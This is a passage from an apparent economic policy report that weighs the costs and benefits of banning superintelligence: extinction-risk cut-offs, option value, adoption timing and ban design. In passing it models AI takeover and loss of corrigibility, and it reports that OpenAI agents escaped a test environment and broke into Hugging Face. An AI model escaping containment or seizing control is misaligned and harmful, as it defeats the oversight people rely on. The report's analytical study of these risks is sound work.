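| $14.2 million, ten years from now, discount rate of 3% | $36 trillion |
| $14.2 million, ten years from now, discount rate of 7% | $25 trillion |
| Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs | $6.5 trillion |
| Chevalier's asteroid figure | $2.6 trillion |

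These values assume that AI is the only catastrophe society faces. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that a society facing several should not necessarily prevent them all, even if the benefit of preventing each one exceeds the cost. Suppose that people would give up 30% of their income to prevent any one of four disasters, and that preventing each costs 25%. Each project is worth its cost on its own, but all four would take all of national income. If μ is 2 and the disasters are unrelated, people would give up at most 46% to prevent two of them, less than the 50% cost, so the country should prevent only one.

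The benefits of policies against the same danger also overlap. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, a pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and then a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and better monitoring would halve the second. Either alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but both together remove only 0.75. In the same way, a government that already pays for AI safety research gets less from a ban than one that does not, and an appraiser who values each policy separately will count some of the benefit twice.

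### People who do not exist yet

The analysis so far counts only people who would be alive when the catastrophe came. Philosophers who hold the total view also count good lives that never begin as a loss, while those who hold person-affecting views do not, because a person who never exists cannot be harmed.

The choice of whether to count future generations can outweigh every other input. Jones values a newborn's life at twice that of an average living American, who is about 40. If an analyst followed him and counted ten future generations of today's size without discounting, the benefit of a ban that prevented extinction would be 21 times as large. A one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk would then be worth about $1,000 trillion to the United States, more than 30 years of its GDP.

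Neither Circular A-4 nor the Green Book gives officials a value for people who would never be born. Official guidance on future generations mostly concerns how to discount effects on people it assumes will exist. For example, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), which predates the October changes, asked officials to run an extra test on any proposal with effects beyond 50 years. They had to repeat the analysis without pure time preference, lowering the starting rate from 3.5% to 3%, and explain how much of the result depended on that preference.

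Shulman and Thornley suggest that officials could count what living citizens would pay for the sake of future people. The US Department of Justice once did something similar when it counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would each pay $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the benefit would be $1.65 billion a year. Even if that continued for ever, it would be worth only about $55 billion today at a 3% discount rate. Future generations would then barely affect the appraisal, whereas they would dominate it on the total view. An analyst who counts future people directly among the victims of a catastrophe must also count them among the losers from any growth that a ban permanently prevents.

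### Where the probabilities come from

Many estimates of AI risk come from surveys. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10%. Such answers are unstable. Shulman and Thornley note that small changes in wording had an implausibly large effect on answers to an earlier survey. Lashkari quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, complaining that many of the questions take the perspective of people already worried about extinction.

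Forecasting tournaments, which reward people for accuracy or good arguments, have produced lower figures. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Superforecasters have excellent forecasting records, but those records come mostly from questions about the next few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

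A third method is to break the danger into steps and multiply their probabilities. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a 50% chance of human-level AI within a century and a 20% chance that it then leads to existential catastrophe, which makes 10%. Joseph Carlsmith used more steps and put the risk at more than 10% by 2070. The multiplication is easy to check, but the probability of each step is still a matter of judgement.

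These figures range from 0.38% to more than 10%, partly because they describe different events. Ord's estimate includes any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, and the researchers in the 2022 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite gave a median of 5% for either extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. People who lost control of their future might still live long lives, and the value of a statistical life cannot measure that loss of control. The estimates also cover different periods. A steady risk of 10% a century is about 1% a decade, but the risk from AI may be concentrated in the years around the arrival of superintelligence.

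Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think that missing data is only part of the difficulty. Insurers can price a risk if they know how often an event happens and how much damage it does, but nobody can list all the events that advanced AI might cause. They propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they were asked to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind speed specified. This method could improve estimates for disasters that people can describe, but it cannot remove the uncertainty about those that nobody has imagined.

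### The part of the risk that a ban removes

All these estimates describe how likely a catastrophe is. As with growth, an appraisal needs only the difference that a ban makes:

Fall in risk = risk without the ban − risk with the ban

The risk of catastrophe under a ban may still be well above zero. Development could move abroad or resume later, developers could break the law, and AI that remains legal could help someone make a biological weapon. A ban might even raise some risks, if a safe superintelligence would have prevented pandemics or wars.

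Suppose the risk is 5% without a ban. A ten-year ban has a 50% chance of holding, and if it does, researchers use the time to bring the eventual risk down to 4%. If the ban fails, the risk stays at 5%. The expected reduction is half a percentage point, worth $24 trillion to Americans at $14.2 million per life, before discounting. An analyst who counted the whole 5% as the reduction would get $241 trillion, ten times too much.

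Someone who thinks the total risk is higher can therefore value a ban less. For example, a person who puts the risk at 90% and expects a ban to lower it to 89.5% should value the ban less than a person who puts it at 2% and expects a ban to lower it to 1%. Each hundredth of a percentage point of reduction is worth about $480 billion to Americans, but no survey, tournament or model can measure a ban's effect that precisely.

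## How much extinction risk faster growth could justify

An appraiser who cannot measure how much a ban would lower the risk of extinction can ask how large that risk would have to be for the ban to be worth its cost. Several economists have estimated this threshold by weighing growth against extinction. Their answers range from about 1 in 90,000 to more than 9 in 10, depending mostly on μ, which measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, and on their assumptions about the value of life.

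### When to stop using a dangerous technology

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones imagines an AI that makes people 10% richer for each year they use it, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it, and afterwards consumption stays where it is. Let *g* be the growth rate, *q* the yearly chance of extinction, and v(c) the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, for people who consume *c*. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as:

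q × v(c) < g

Society should therefore stop when v(c) reaches g / q, which here is 10. Americans now value a year of life at about six years' consumption, so they should start using the AI. They should stop later because, as they get richer, they gain less from extra money and have more to lose by dying. If *c* is a multiple of today's consumption:

v(c) = (6 + 1 / (μ − 1)) × c^(μ − 1) − 1 / (μ − 1), or 6 + ln c when μ = 1

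When μ is 2, this equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when people consume 1.57 times as much as today. When μ is 1, consumption has to rise 55-fold to reach the same value.

| μ | Years of use | Final consumption, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 1.25 | 13 | 3.8 times | 13% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

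Jones reports results for 1, 2 and 3. The row for 1.25, the value the Treasury's reviewers recommended, comes from the same formula.

If the yearly risk were 2%, society should stop using the AI once a year of life was worth five years' consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so society should not use the AI at all, whatever the value of μ. The same is true of any yearly risk above about 1.7%. When μ is 1, the best policy therefore changes from 40 years of use to none as the yearly risk rises from 1% to 2%, and nobody can tell those risks apart. Jones describes both figures as "completely made up".

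### The largest one-time risk worth taking

Jones's second model is closer to the choice a legislature would face, because the economy keeps growing at 2% a year without the AI. With it, there is a single chance *p* of immediate extinction, and survivors enjoy growth of 10% a year. If W is the welfare of everyone over all future years, the AI is worth the risk when:

(1 − p) × W with AI > W without AI

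Cut-off risk = 1 − (W without AI / W with AI)

Jones discounts the future at 1% a year and assumes that each person has a 1% chance of dying in any year, so welfare in later years shrinks by 2% a year in total. At a μ of 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, in units of today's yearly consumption. That is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Adding up all future years gives:

W = 7 / 0.02 − 1 / (0.02 + g)

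W without AI = 350 − 25 = 325

W with AI = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

Cut-off risk = 1 − 325 / 341.7 = 4.9%

Growth of 10% adds only 16.7 to welfare, while extinction would destroy all welfare. Even unlimited wealth tomorrow could add only 25, raising the cut-off to 7.1%. At a μ of 1, welfare has no such ceiling, so faster growth can add enough to justify enormous risks.

| μ | Growth of 10% | Unlimited wealth at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
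|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 1.25 | 17% | 32% | 40% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The row for 1.25 again applies Jones's formula to the British value. If μ is 1 or lower, unlimited wealth justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values above 1.

This is a simple case of the explicit welfare analysis that Freeman and Groom recommended for transformational projects, because it compares expected welfare with and without the AI instead of discounting sums of money at a standard rate. A British official could use the reviewers' values of 1.25 for μ, 0.5% for time preference and 1.5% for ordinary growth. With a constant population and a year of life valued at six years' consumption, the cut-off would be 17%, the same as with Jones's inputs.

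### Longer lives

The last column of the table shows the case where AI also halves the yearly death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. At a μ of 2, welfare with AI rises to 458 and the cut-off rises from 4.9% to 29%. Jones's explanation is that mortality and extinction risk are in the same units, so someone who wants to stay alive cares about the total chance of dying, whether from cancer or AI.

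The result is the same if the calculation counts only people alive today and they discount their own future at 1% a year, because the inputs do not change.

The cut-off does depend on how much of the medical progress requires superintelligence. If the AI that stays legal under a ban halved the death rate by itself, the cut-off for superintelligence would fall back to 4.3%. If legal AI achieved half of that reduction, the cut-off would be about 18%. The share that requires superintelligence therefore matters more than whether growth would be 10% or 30%, since at a μ of 2 the faster growth raises the cut-off only from 4.9% to 6.3%.

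Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. Jones lowers his discount rate from 1% to −0.45% for the case of unlimited wealth and a μ of 2. The cut-off then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, because extinction destroys a more valuable future, but rises from 30% to 91% if people live longer. The 91% figure depends partly on his assumption that the birth rate stays the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow permanently faster. When he instead fixes the number of births and ignores discounting, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

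### Why Growiec and Prettner find a much lower cut-off

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add the possibility that disaster comes late. They think explosive growth would require AI to take over the main decisions in the economy, because human managers would be too slow. People would then be safe only if the AI's goals matched human interests and the AI was corrigible, meaning that its goals could still be corrected as circumstances changed. Their chance of doom combines four probabilities:

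Chance of doom = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

Here p1 is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p2 that it takes over, p3 that its goals are wrong from the start, and p4 that they are right at first but cannot be corrected later. With made-up values of 50%, 50%, 20% and 10%, the total is 7%, including 2 percentage points from the delayed disaster.

A takeover by a safe and corrigible AI always ranks above no takeover, and immediate extinction always ranks last. A boom that ends in extinction can rank above or below no takeover, depending on how long the boom lasts. With a discount rate of 3%, Growiec and Prettner calculate that growth of 30% a year would justify certain extinction after 42 years if μ is 1, but only after 196 years if μ is 1.5, the value they prefer. If the danger keeps rising as people consume more, growth would never justify it when μ is 1.5.

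Growiec and Prettner's cut-off for immediate extinction is 0.28%, far below any in Jones's results. Most of the gap comes from different ways of valuing life. Jones sets the value of a year of life at six years' consumption, regardless of μ. Growiec and Prettner assume that life at bare subsistence is worth nothing and that everything above subsistence adds value. Their published cut-offs imply that people start at about 47,000 times subsistence, where the value of life is very sensitive to μ.

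| μ | Cut-off in Growiec and Prettner | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 |

Valuing a year of life at 430 years' consumption puts it at about $17 million for an American, compared with the $250,000, or about 6 years' consumption, that Jones infers from people's behaviour. Replacing 430 with 6 and changing nothing else raises the cut-off from 0.28% to 16%. A department that values lives at official rates in all its other appraisals could hardly use the 0.28% cut-off for this one.

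Governments may still have reason to be more cautious than individual choices suggest. Growiec and Prettner cite work in evolutionary theory which holds that people should fear a risk that strikes everyone together more than an equal risk that strikes them separately. Jones admits that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would disagree. An appraiser who considers extinction worse could add an explicit premium for it, so that ministers can see its size.

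### When standing still is also dangerous

These calculations all assume that a world without advanced AI is safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) drops that assumption. If dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons already exist, people run a risk every year until they find better protection, and faster progress brings that protection sooner. Growth also makes people richer, so they lose less by giving up some consumption for safety and have a more valuable future to protect. An earlier abstract of the paper calls the resulting pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", in which danger first rises with technology and then falls.

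The argument depends on separating state risk, which builds up with time spent at a given level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from each new step. Suppose that humanity needs 60 years to get through a dangerous stage, with a state risk of 0.5% a year, and has to run ten risky experiments on the way. (These figures are imaginary.)

| Path | Risk in each experiment | Total chance of extinction |
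|---|---|---|
| 60 years at the present speed | 1% | 33% |
| 30 years at double speed | 1% | 22% |
| 30 years at double speed | 2% | 30% |
| 30 years at double speed | 3% | 37% |
| No progress for 200 years | No experiments | 63% |

Faster growth lowers total risk unless haste makes each experiment much more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this exception in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk may then be limited, but is still above zero as long as there is any state risk. They also accept that permanent stagnation can avoid transition risk altogether if people never run the most advanced experiments.

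How much this counts against a ban depends on how high the risk of extinction already is. Growiec and Prettner argue that humanity could expect to survive for hundreds of thousands of years if natural disasters were the only threat, and that nuclear and biological weapons cut this by a factor of 10 to 100. They think unsafe AI would cut it to decades. If the existing risk is 0.01% a year instead of 0.5%, getting through the dangerous stage in half the time removes only 0.3 percentage points of risk, and even a small increase in risk from AI would outweigh that reduction.

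A superintelligence ban also differs from stagnation because research on vaccines, monitoring and narrower AI could continue, as could the growth that pays for safety. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as a single quantity that moves faster or slower, whereas a regulator can also change its direction. Their argument counts against a ban only to the extent that superintelligence would provide protection that permitted technology could not provide, or could provide only much later.

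### Slower development and races

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a policy between full speed and prohibition. A regulator caps the monthly risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control, at roughly 1%, but allows development to be delayed by no more than a year because a rival would otherwise catch up. The laboratory divides its computing power between customers, more capable models and safety research.

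Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the regulator can allow 30 months. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap permits, so safety research would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, this work takes at least 17.2 months. Safety research could therefore proceed at 57% of the assumed rate and still finish within 30 months, but at any lower rate, developers could not meet both the danger cap and the time limit.

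Available computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a laboratory that starts a year late can repeat its original research programme with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. In the main scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers would get nothing for the first two years and lose 13% of the value of services over five years. In Gan's companion paper, a smaller sacrifice by customers, with no delay to development, cuts the risk from 75% to 51%.

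The starting figure of 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these results show how the parts of the analysis combine and are not predictions. Gan also does not value risk and services on a common scale. If loss of control is treated as equivalent to extinction, a remaining risk of 8% would still exceed Jones's cut-off for 10% growth when μ is 2, but would fall below the cut-off when μ is 1.25. The more useful lesson for an appraiser is that a one-year slowdown belongs on the list of options. If it removed most of the danger, a longer ban should get credit only for reducing the danger that remained.

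Companies are unlikely to choose the path that is best for society. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that in a large enough market, firms race to build human-level AI even though they expect its arrival to leave them worse off. They also find that splitting the same resources among more firms makes matters worse, because each firm puts more into speed and less into safety.

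*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason why fear of catastrophe may not stop such a race. Suppose a company expects to gain 10 by finishing first and 2 by finishing second, but faces a 5% chance of losing 1,000 in a catastrophe whoever wins. Its expected result is −40 if it finishes first and −48 if it finishes second, so it races. The risk of catastrophe lowers both figures by 50 and so doesn't affect the choice. It would affect the choice if the company could lower the risk by holding back, as a leader far ahead of its rivals might.

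An appraiser therefore cannot take continued investment as evidence that the risk is below a sensible cut-off. The same reasoning applies to countries, but Jones's model has one decision-maker for the whole world, so an appraiser cannot use it to estimate how much a ban by one country would achieve.

### Using a cut-off in an appraisal

A cut-off is a form of break-even analysis, and an official can compare it with estimates of the actual risk. Those estimates have to give the chance of extinction if developers build superintelligence, so the relevant figure from Toby Ord is his 20% chance of disaster once human-level AI arrives, not his overall 10%.

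Jones's cut-offs also assume that survivors are certain to get the faster growth. If superintelligence had only a 10% chance of raising growth to 10% a year, but the extinction risk was the same whether or not growth rose, the cut-off would fall from 4.9% to 0.5% at a μ of 2, and from 17% to 2% at a μ of 1.25. If a ban still left a 1% chance of extinction, the 4.9% cut-off would rise to 5.8%.

Using average consumption leaves out large differences in how much people have to gain. At a μ of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13. The poorer person would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% in return for 10% growth in their own consumption, while the richer person would accept only up to 0.8%. But poorer people would have little reason to accept any extinction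 risk if the growth went mostly to the owners of AI companies.

The calculation needs to treat disasters short of extinction separately. Growiec and Prettner group the permanent loss of human control with extinction, but people might still find life worth living under an AI they didn't control. If loss of control halved welfare and nobody died, Jones's cut-off at a μ of 2 would double to 9.8%. An appraiser can add scenarios to the welfare formula, each with its own population and consumption, but would also have to supply a probability for each.

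## The value of waiting and the cost of delay

Jones's cut-offs for a one-time risk assume that a government decides once, with only today's knowledge. But it could also wait. If researchers find out over the next ten years whether superintelligence would be safe, a country that has not built it can act on the answer, which may come too late for a country that already has.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of choice in a 1974 paper on whether to develop a natural area. They showed that because a preserved area can still be developed later, while development cannot be undone, a cost-benefit analysis should give preservation extra value, even if the decision-maker is indifferent to risk. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year, finding that analysts who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will approve irreversible projects too often.

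Economists call this extra credit option value. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies. A company that could build a factory holds something like a financial option, which it uses up by building. It should therefore build only if the expected profit exceeds the value of waiting. Analysts call this way of valuing flexibility real options.

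### Build now or wait

Suppose there is an 80% chance that superintelligence would be safe and bring gains of 100, and a 20% chance that it would be unsafe and cause a loss of 300. (All these figures are imaginary.)

Value of building now = 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

If the only alternative were never to build, the government should allow it. Now suppose the government can wait ten years, learn the answer, and allow only a safe system. It avoids the loss but receives the gains ten years late. At a discount rate of 3%:

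Value of waiting = 0.8 × 100 / 1.03^10 = 59.5

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Build now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is permanent and the answer arrives | 20 | 59.5 |
| The harm is permanent and no answer arrives | 20 | 14.9 |
| The harm is permanent and the test misses half of unsafe systems | 20 | 37.2 |
| People can undo most of the harm, leaving a loss of 30, and the answer arrives | 74 | 59.5 |

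Waiting has no option value in the second row because the government knows no more after ten years than it did at the start. It makes the same choice later and loses 5.1. In the last row, people can build the system, discover the fault and repair most of the damage, so the losses from waiting exceed the gains.

Waiting for a certain answer is better than building now when:

Chance of harm × loss > chance of safety × gains × share of the gains lost to delay

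In the first row, this is 60 against 20.5. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance that the answer will arrive is above about 11%, so the government does not have to be confident that it will. An analyst who has valued each outcome in this way should not add option value separately, since the 59.5 already includes it.

### What official guidance says

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 allows agencies to treat postponing a decision as an option. If time will reduce uncertainty and some costs are irreversible, agencies can assign a benefit to delay and count it as a cost of acting immediately. They must also analyse the harm that delay could do to health, safety and the environment.

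The Circular, however, discusses delaying the regulation, not the technology. Opponents of a superintelligence ban could use the passage to argue that the government should wait for better evidence before closing laboratories. Supporters could reply that developers might build the system in the meantime, after which a ban would achieve nothing. An agency would have to value both the option to build later and the option to ban later, and assess which one it is more likely to lose.

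Britain's Green Book has also recommended real options analysis for proposals where officials expect to learn more and can change course. HM Treasury's supplementary guidance on climate change applies the method to flood defences. Engineers can build a modest wall on foundations strong enough to carry a higher one, then raise it only if the sea rises quickly. Under a comparable AI policy, the government would pay now for inspectors and for tracking advanced chips, so that it could impose a ban quickly if needed.

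### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors that can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back.

In their main example, the chance that the technology is harmful starts at 20%. If it is harmful, the harm takes 20 years on average to appear, half of the sectors using it are stuck with it, and the damage is one to five times what those sectors produce. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident. A sector should adopt the technology once this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck:

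Gain this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

The old technology improves by 2% a year. The next table applies the rule for two rates of improvement in the new one.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is harmful | Sectors that should have adopted, new technology improving by 2.6% a year | The same, at 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
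| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why, after the first few decades, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. First, damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster improvement also means larger losses. Second, when a technology improves quickly, most of its value comes in the distant future, so a short delay gives up little of the total. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

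The model supports caution, but not necessarily a ban on development. In the model, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is a rule that keeps it out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and lets other sectors choose freely. That works for a chatbot in schools, but it would not work for a system that could escape from the sector using it. The model also cannot represent explosive growth, because it needs growth to stay below the discount rate, which is 4% in the example.

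### Learning by using

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed regardless of how many sectors use the technology. Joshua Gans changed that assumption in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) and reached a different conclusion. If people discover harms only by using AI, slow adoption also slows learning. He finds that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can later abandon the technology.

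The earlier example shows when Gans's argument applies to superintelligence. Suppose people can learn whether the system is safe only by running it, and that a trial at a tenth of full scale would be enough. If the trial brings a tenth of the gains and risks a tenth of the loss, the trial is worth 2. Expanding a safe system to full scale ten years later adds 53.6, for a total of 55.6, far more than the 20 from building at full scale now. But if even a small trial could cause the full loss of 300, the total falls to 1.6. Gans's argument is therefore strong only for systems that people can contain.

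A ban would also still allow some learning from use, because companies could keep running less capable AI. OpenAI and outside evaluators learned a good deal from the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, none of which were superintelligent. Nobody knows how far such lessons would apply to systems that surpass people at nearly everything.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and as time passes. In each period the company decides how far to scale up, and it cannot scale back down. The regulator may know less than the company, and the company cares less about harm to others, or gains more from success, than the regulator does.

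Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, under which the regulator caps the scale of the technology and resets the cap as evidence arrives. The cap is the scale the regulator would choose if it ran the company itself. They prove that no other policy has a better worst-case result, whatever the company privately knows and however strongly it favours risk. A company that stays below the cap may have seen a warning sign that the regulator missed, or may want to keep its options open. Because the company is more willing to take risks than the regulator, its restraint benefits society too.

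The proof does not determine how high the cap should be. A superintelligence ban is equivalent to a cap just below superintelligence, and under the model a ban would be justified for as long as the regulator expected anything higher to do more harm than good. In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that a widely signed 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm.

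### When a ban is hard to undo

In the two-period example, the government lifts its ban as soon as it learns that the system is safe, but a real government might not. If there is a chance *k* that the ban stays in force anyway, waiting is worth 59.5 × (1 − k), which exceeds the 20 from building now only if *k* is below 66%. This limit would be lower if the system were more likely to be safe. At a 95% chance of safety, building now is worth 80 and waiting only 70.7, so the government should not wait even if it is certain to lift the ban on time.

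A ban could outlast its purpose for several reasons. Researchers would move to other work, and fewer students would train to replace them. This loss of expertise might be smaller than in nuclear engineering because developers can store software and published papers for decades, but they cannot store the judgement of an experienced team. The inspectors who enforced the ban would have jobs and budgets to defend. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds that a campaign that stigmatises the whole idea of superintelligence is more likely than a decision by technical officials to produce a permanent ban.

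Bostrom thinks a ban is most likely to become permanent if it is a strictly enforced global agreement, because development could not continue anywhere. A ban with gaps is easier to reverse but reduces the risk less. He also warns that computing hardware could keep improving during a ban. When the ban ended, AI might then advance suddenly, leaving people little time to adapt.

A country that waits could also lose its lead. If a rival builds the system now, the country bears the whole danger, an expected loss of 60, and imports 60% of the expected gains, worth 48, for a net of −12. Waiting is still better than building as long as the chance of a rival doing this is below about 55%. If the country planned to delay by only a year or two, and its lead was longer than that, the chance would be close to zero. Bostrom considers a pause by a leading developer relatively attractive because it ends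 by itself when a competitor catches up. He also notes that current leads last only a few months.

### The cost of delay in lives

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Some of them might have lived much longer if superintelligence had arrived in time, and lifting a ban later would not bring them back. Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, centres his analysis on this loss and compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

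His calculation covers only people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone at once. If *x* is the chance of failure, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

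If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%. Bostrom does not treat either figure as an acceptable risk, because a government could launch later, after more safety research. He therefore calculates how long existing people should want to wait. The table gives some of his results, which depend on the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year.

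| Risk removed each year | Discount rate | Initial risk of 5% | Initial risk of 20% | Initial risk of 50% | Initial risk of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 1% | 3% | No wait | No wait | 29 years | 76 years |
| 10% | 0% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 10% | 3% | No wait | 2.6 years | 11 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 0% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

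The longest waits come when the risk is high and falls slowly. Bostrom's assumptions imply a simple stopping rule when there is no discounting. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m1 the rate after it, and *k* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. People should launch when the risk has fallen to:

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + k)

If the annual death rate is 2.5% before superintelligence and 0.07% after, and safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, then at a risk of 19%, waiting another year would cause about as many deaths as it prevented.

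Bostrom's constant annual death rate of 2.5%, which gives people 40 more years on average, is too high for short delays. Only about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and putting that rate into the formula lowers the launch risk from 19% to about 6%. The figure would rise again as today's population aged, but existing people would lose much less from a delay of a few years than the table suggests.

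Like Jones's cut-offs, the estimate depends on what medicine could achieve under a ban. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, with a 50% initial risk, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3 if some other advance lowered death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence. He gives no probability for such an advance.

Bostrom advises developing the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the real system to study. In one of his scenarios, the first 1.3 years of such a pause remove almost half of the remaining risk. A ban on development would rule out research on the real system. His advice assumes that the danger begins at deployment, but OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from inside a test environment. If an undeployed superintelligence could escape in the same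 way, the pause would start after the most dangerous step.

### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, although many people alive today care about them. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept a large risk of extinction in return for a thousand years of life. This doubt matters in an official appraisal because none of the surveys and wage studies behind the value of a statistical life covers an extra 1,360 years. Third, Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom does not discuss whether anyone should ask them.

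In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he does not think ethics is only about the interests of existing people. He wanted to examine one part of a complicated question at a time. One commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality.

The best wait before launching superintelligence is much longer if the model counts humanity's survival instead of individual lives. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of superintelligence against other threats to humanity. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the yearly reduction in AI risk has fallen to the yearly risk from everything else. If other threats carry a 0.1% risk of extinction a year, and AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait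 is 29 years. In Bostrom's model, which counts individual lives, it is eight months. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble.

### How a ban should end

The main proposals differ on whether and when a ban should end. The Sanders and Casar ban would be permanent, the one in *A Narrow Path* would last twenty years, and the Statement on Superintelligence makes the end depend on scientific consensus and public support.

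The next table compares these designs in the earlier two-period example, with a fixed term of ten years. It assumes a 50% chance that the answer arrives within ten years, and that otherwise it never arrives. The last column shows the results when the loss from an unsafe system is 500 instead of 300.

| Policy | Value with a loss of 300 | Value with a loss of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 20 | −20 |
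| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 |
| Ten-year ban that ends whatever the evidence | 14.9 | −14.9 |
| Ban that ends only on evidence of safety | 29.8 | 29.8 |
| Ban that ends after ten years unless there is evidence of danger | 37.2 | 22.3 |

Both designs that respond to evidence do better than a permanent ban or a fixed term. The choice between them depends on what should happen if no answer arrives. In that case, the ban should end if building is worth the risk given what is known now, as it is with a loss of 300, and continue otherwise.

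A later legislature could change any of these terms, but the original law determines who has to act. Supporters have to win a new vote to keep a fixed-term ban, while opponents have to win one to end a permanent ban. Koh and Sanguanmoo's second result is that, among the policies that give the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator never has reason to abandon. A regulator committed to a fixed date may want to break its promise if alarming evidence appears the month before.

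Bostrom also finds an advantage to flexibility in simulations that compare the best fixed pause with a policy that launches or waits according to periodic safety tests. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are better off on average with testing in both scenarios.

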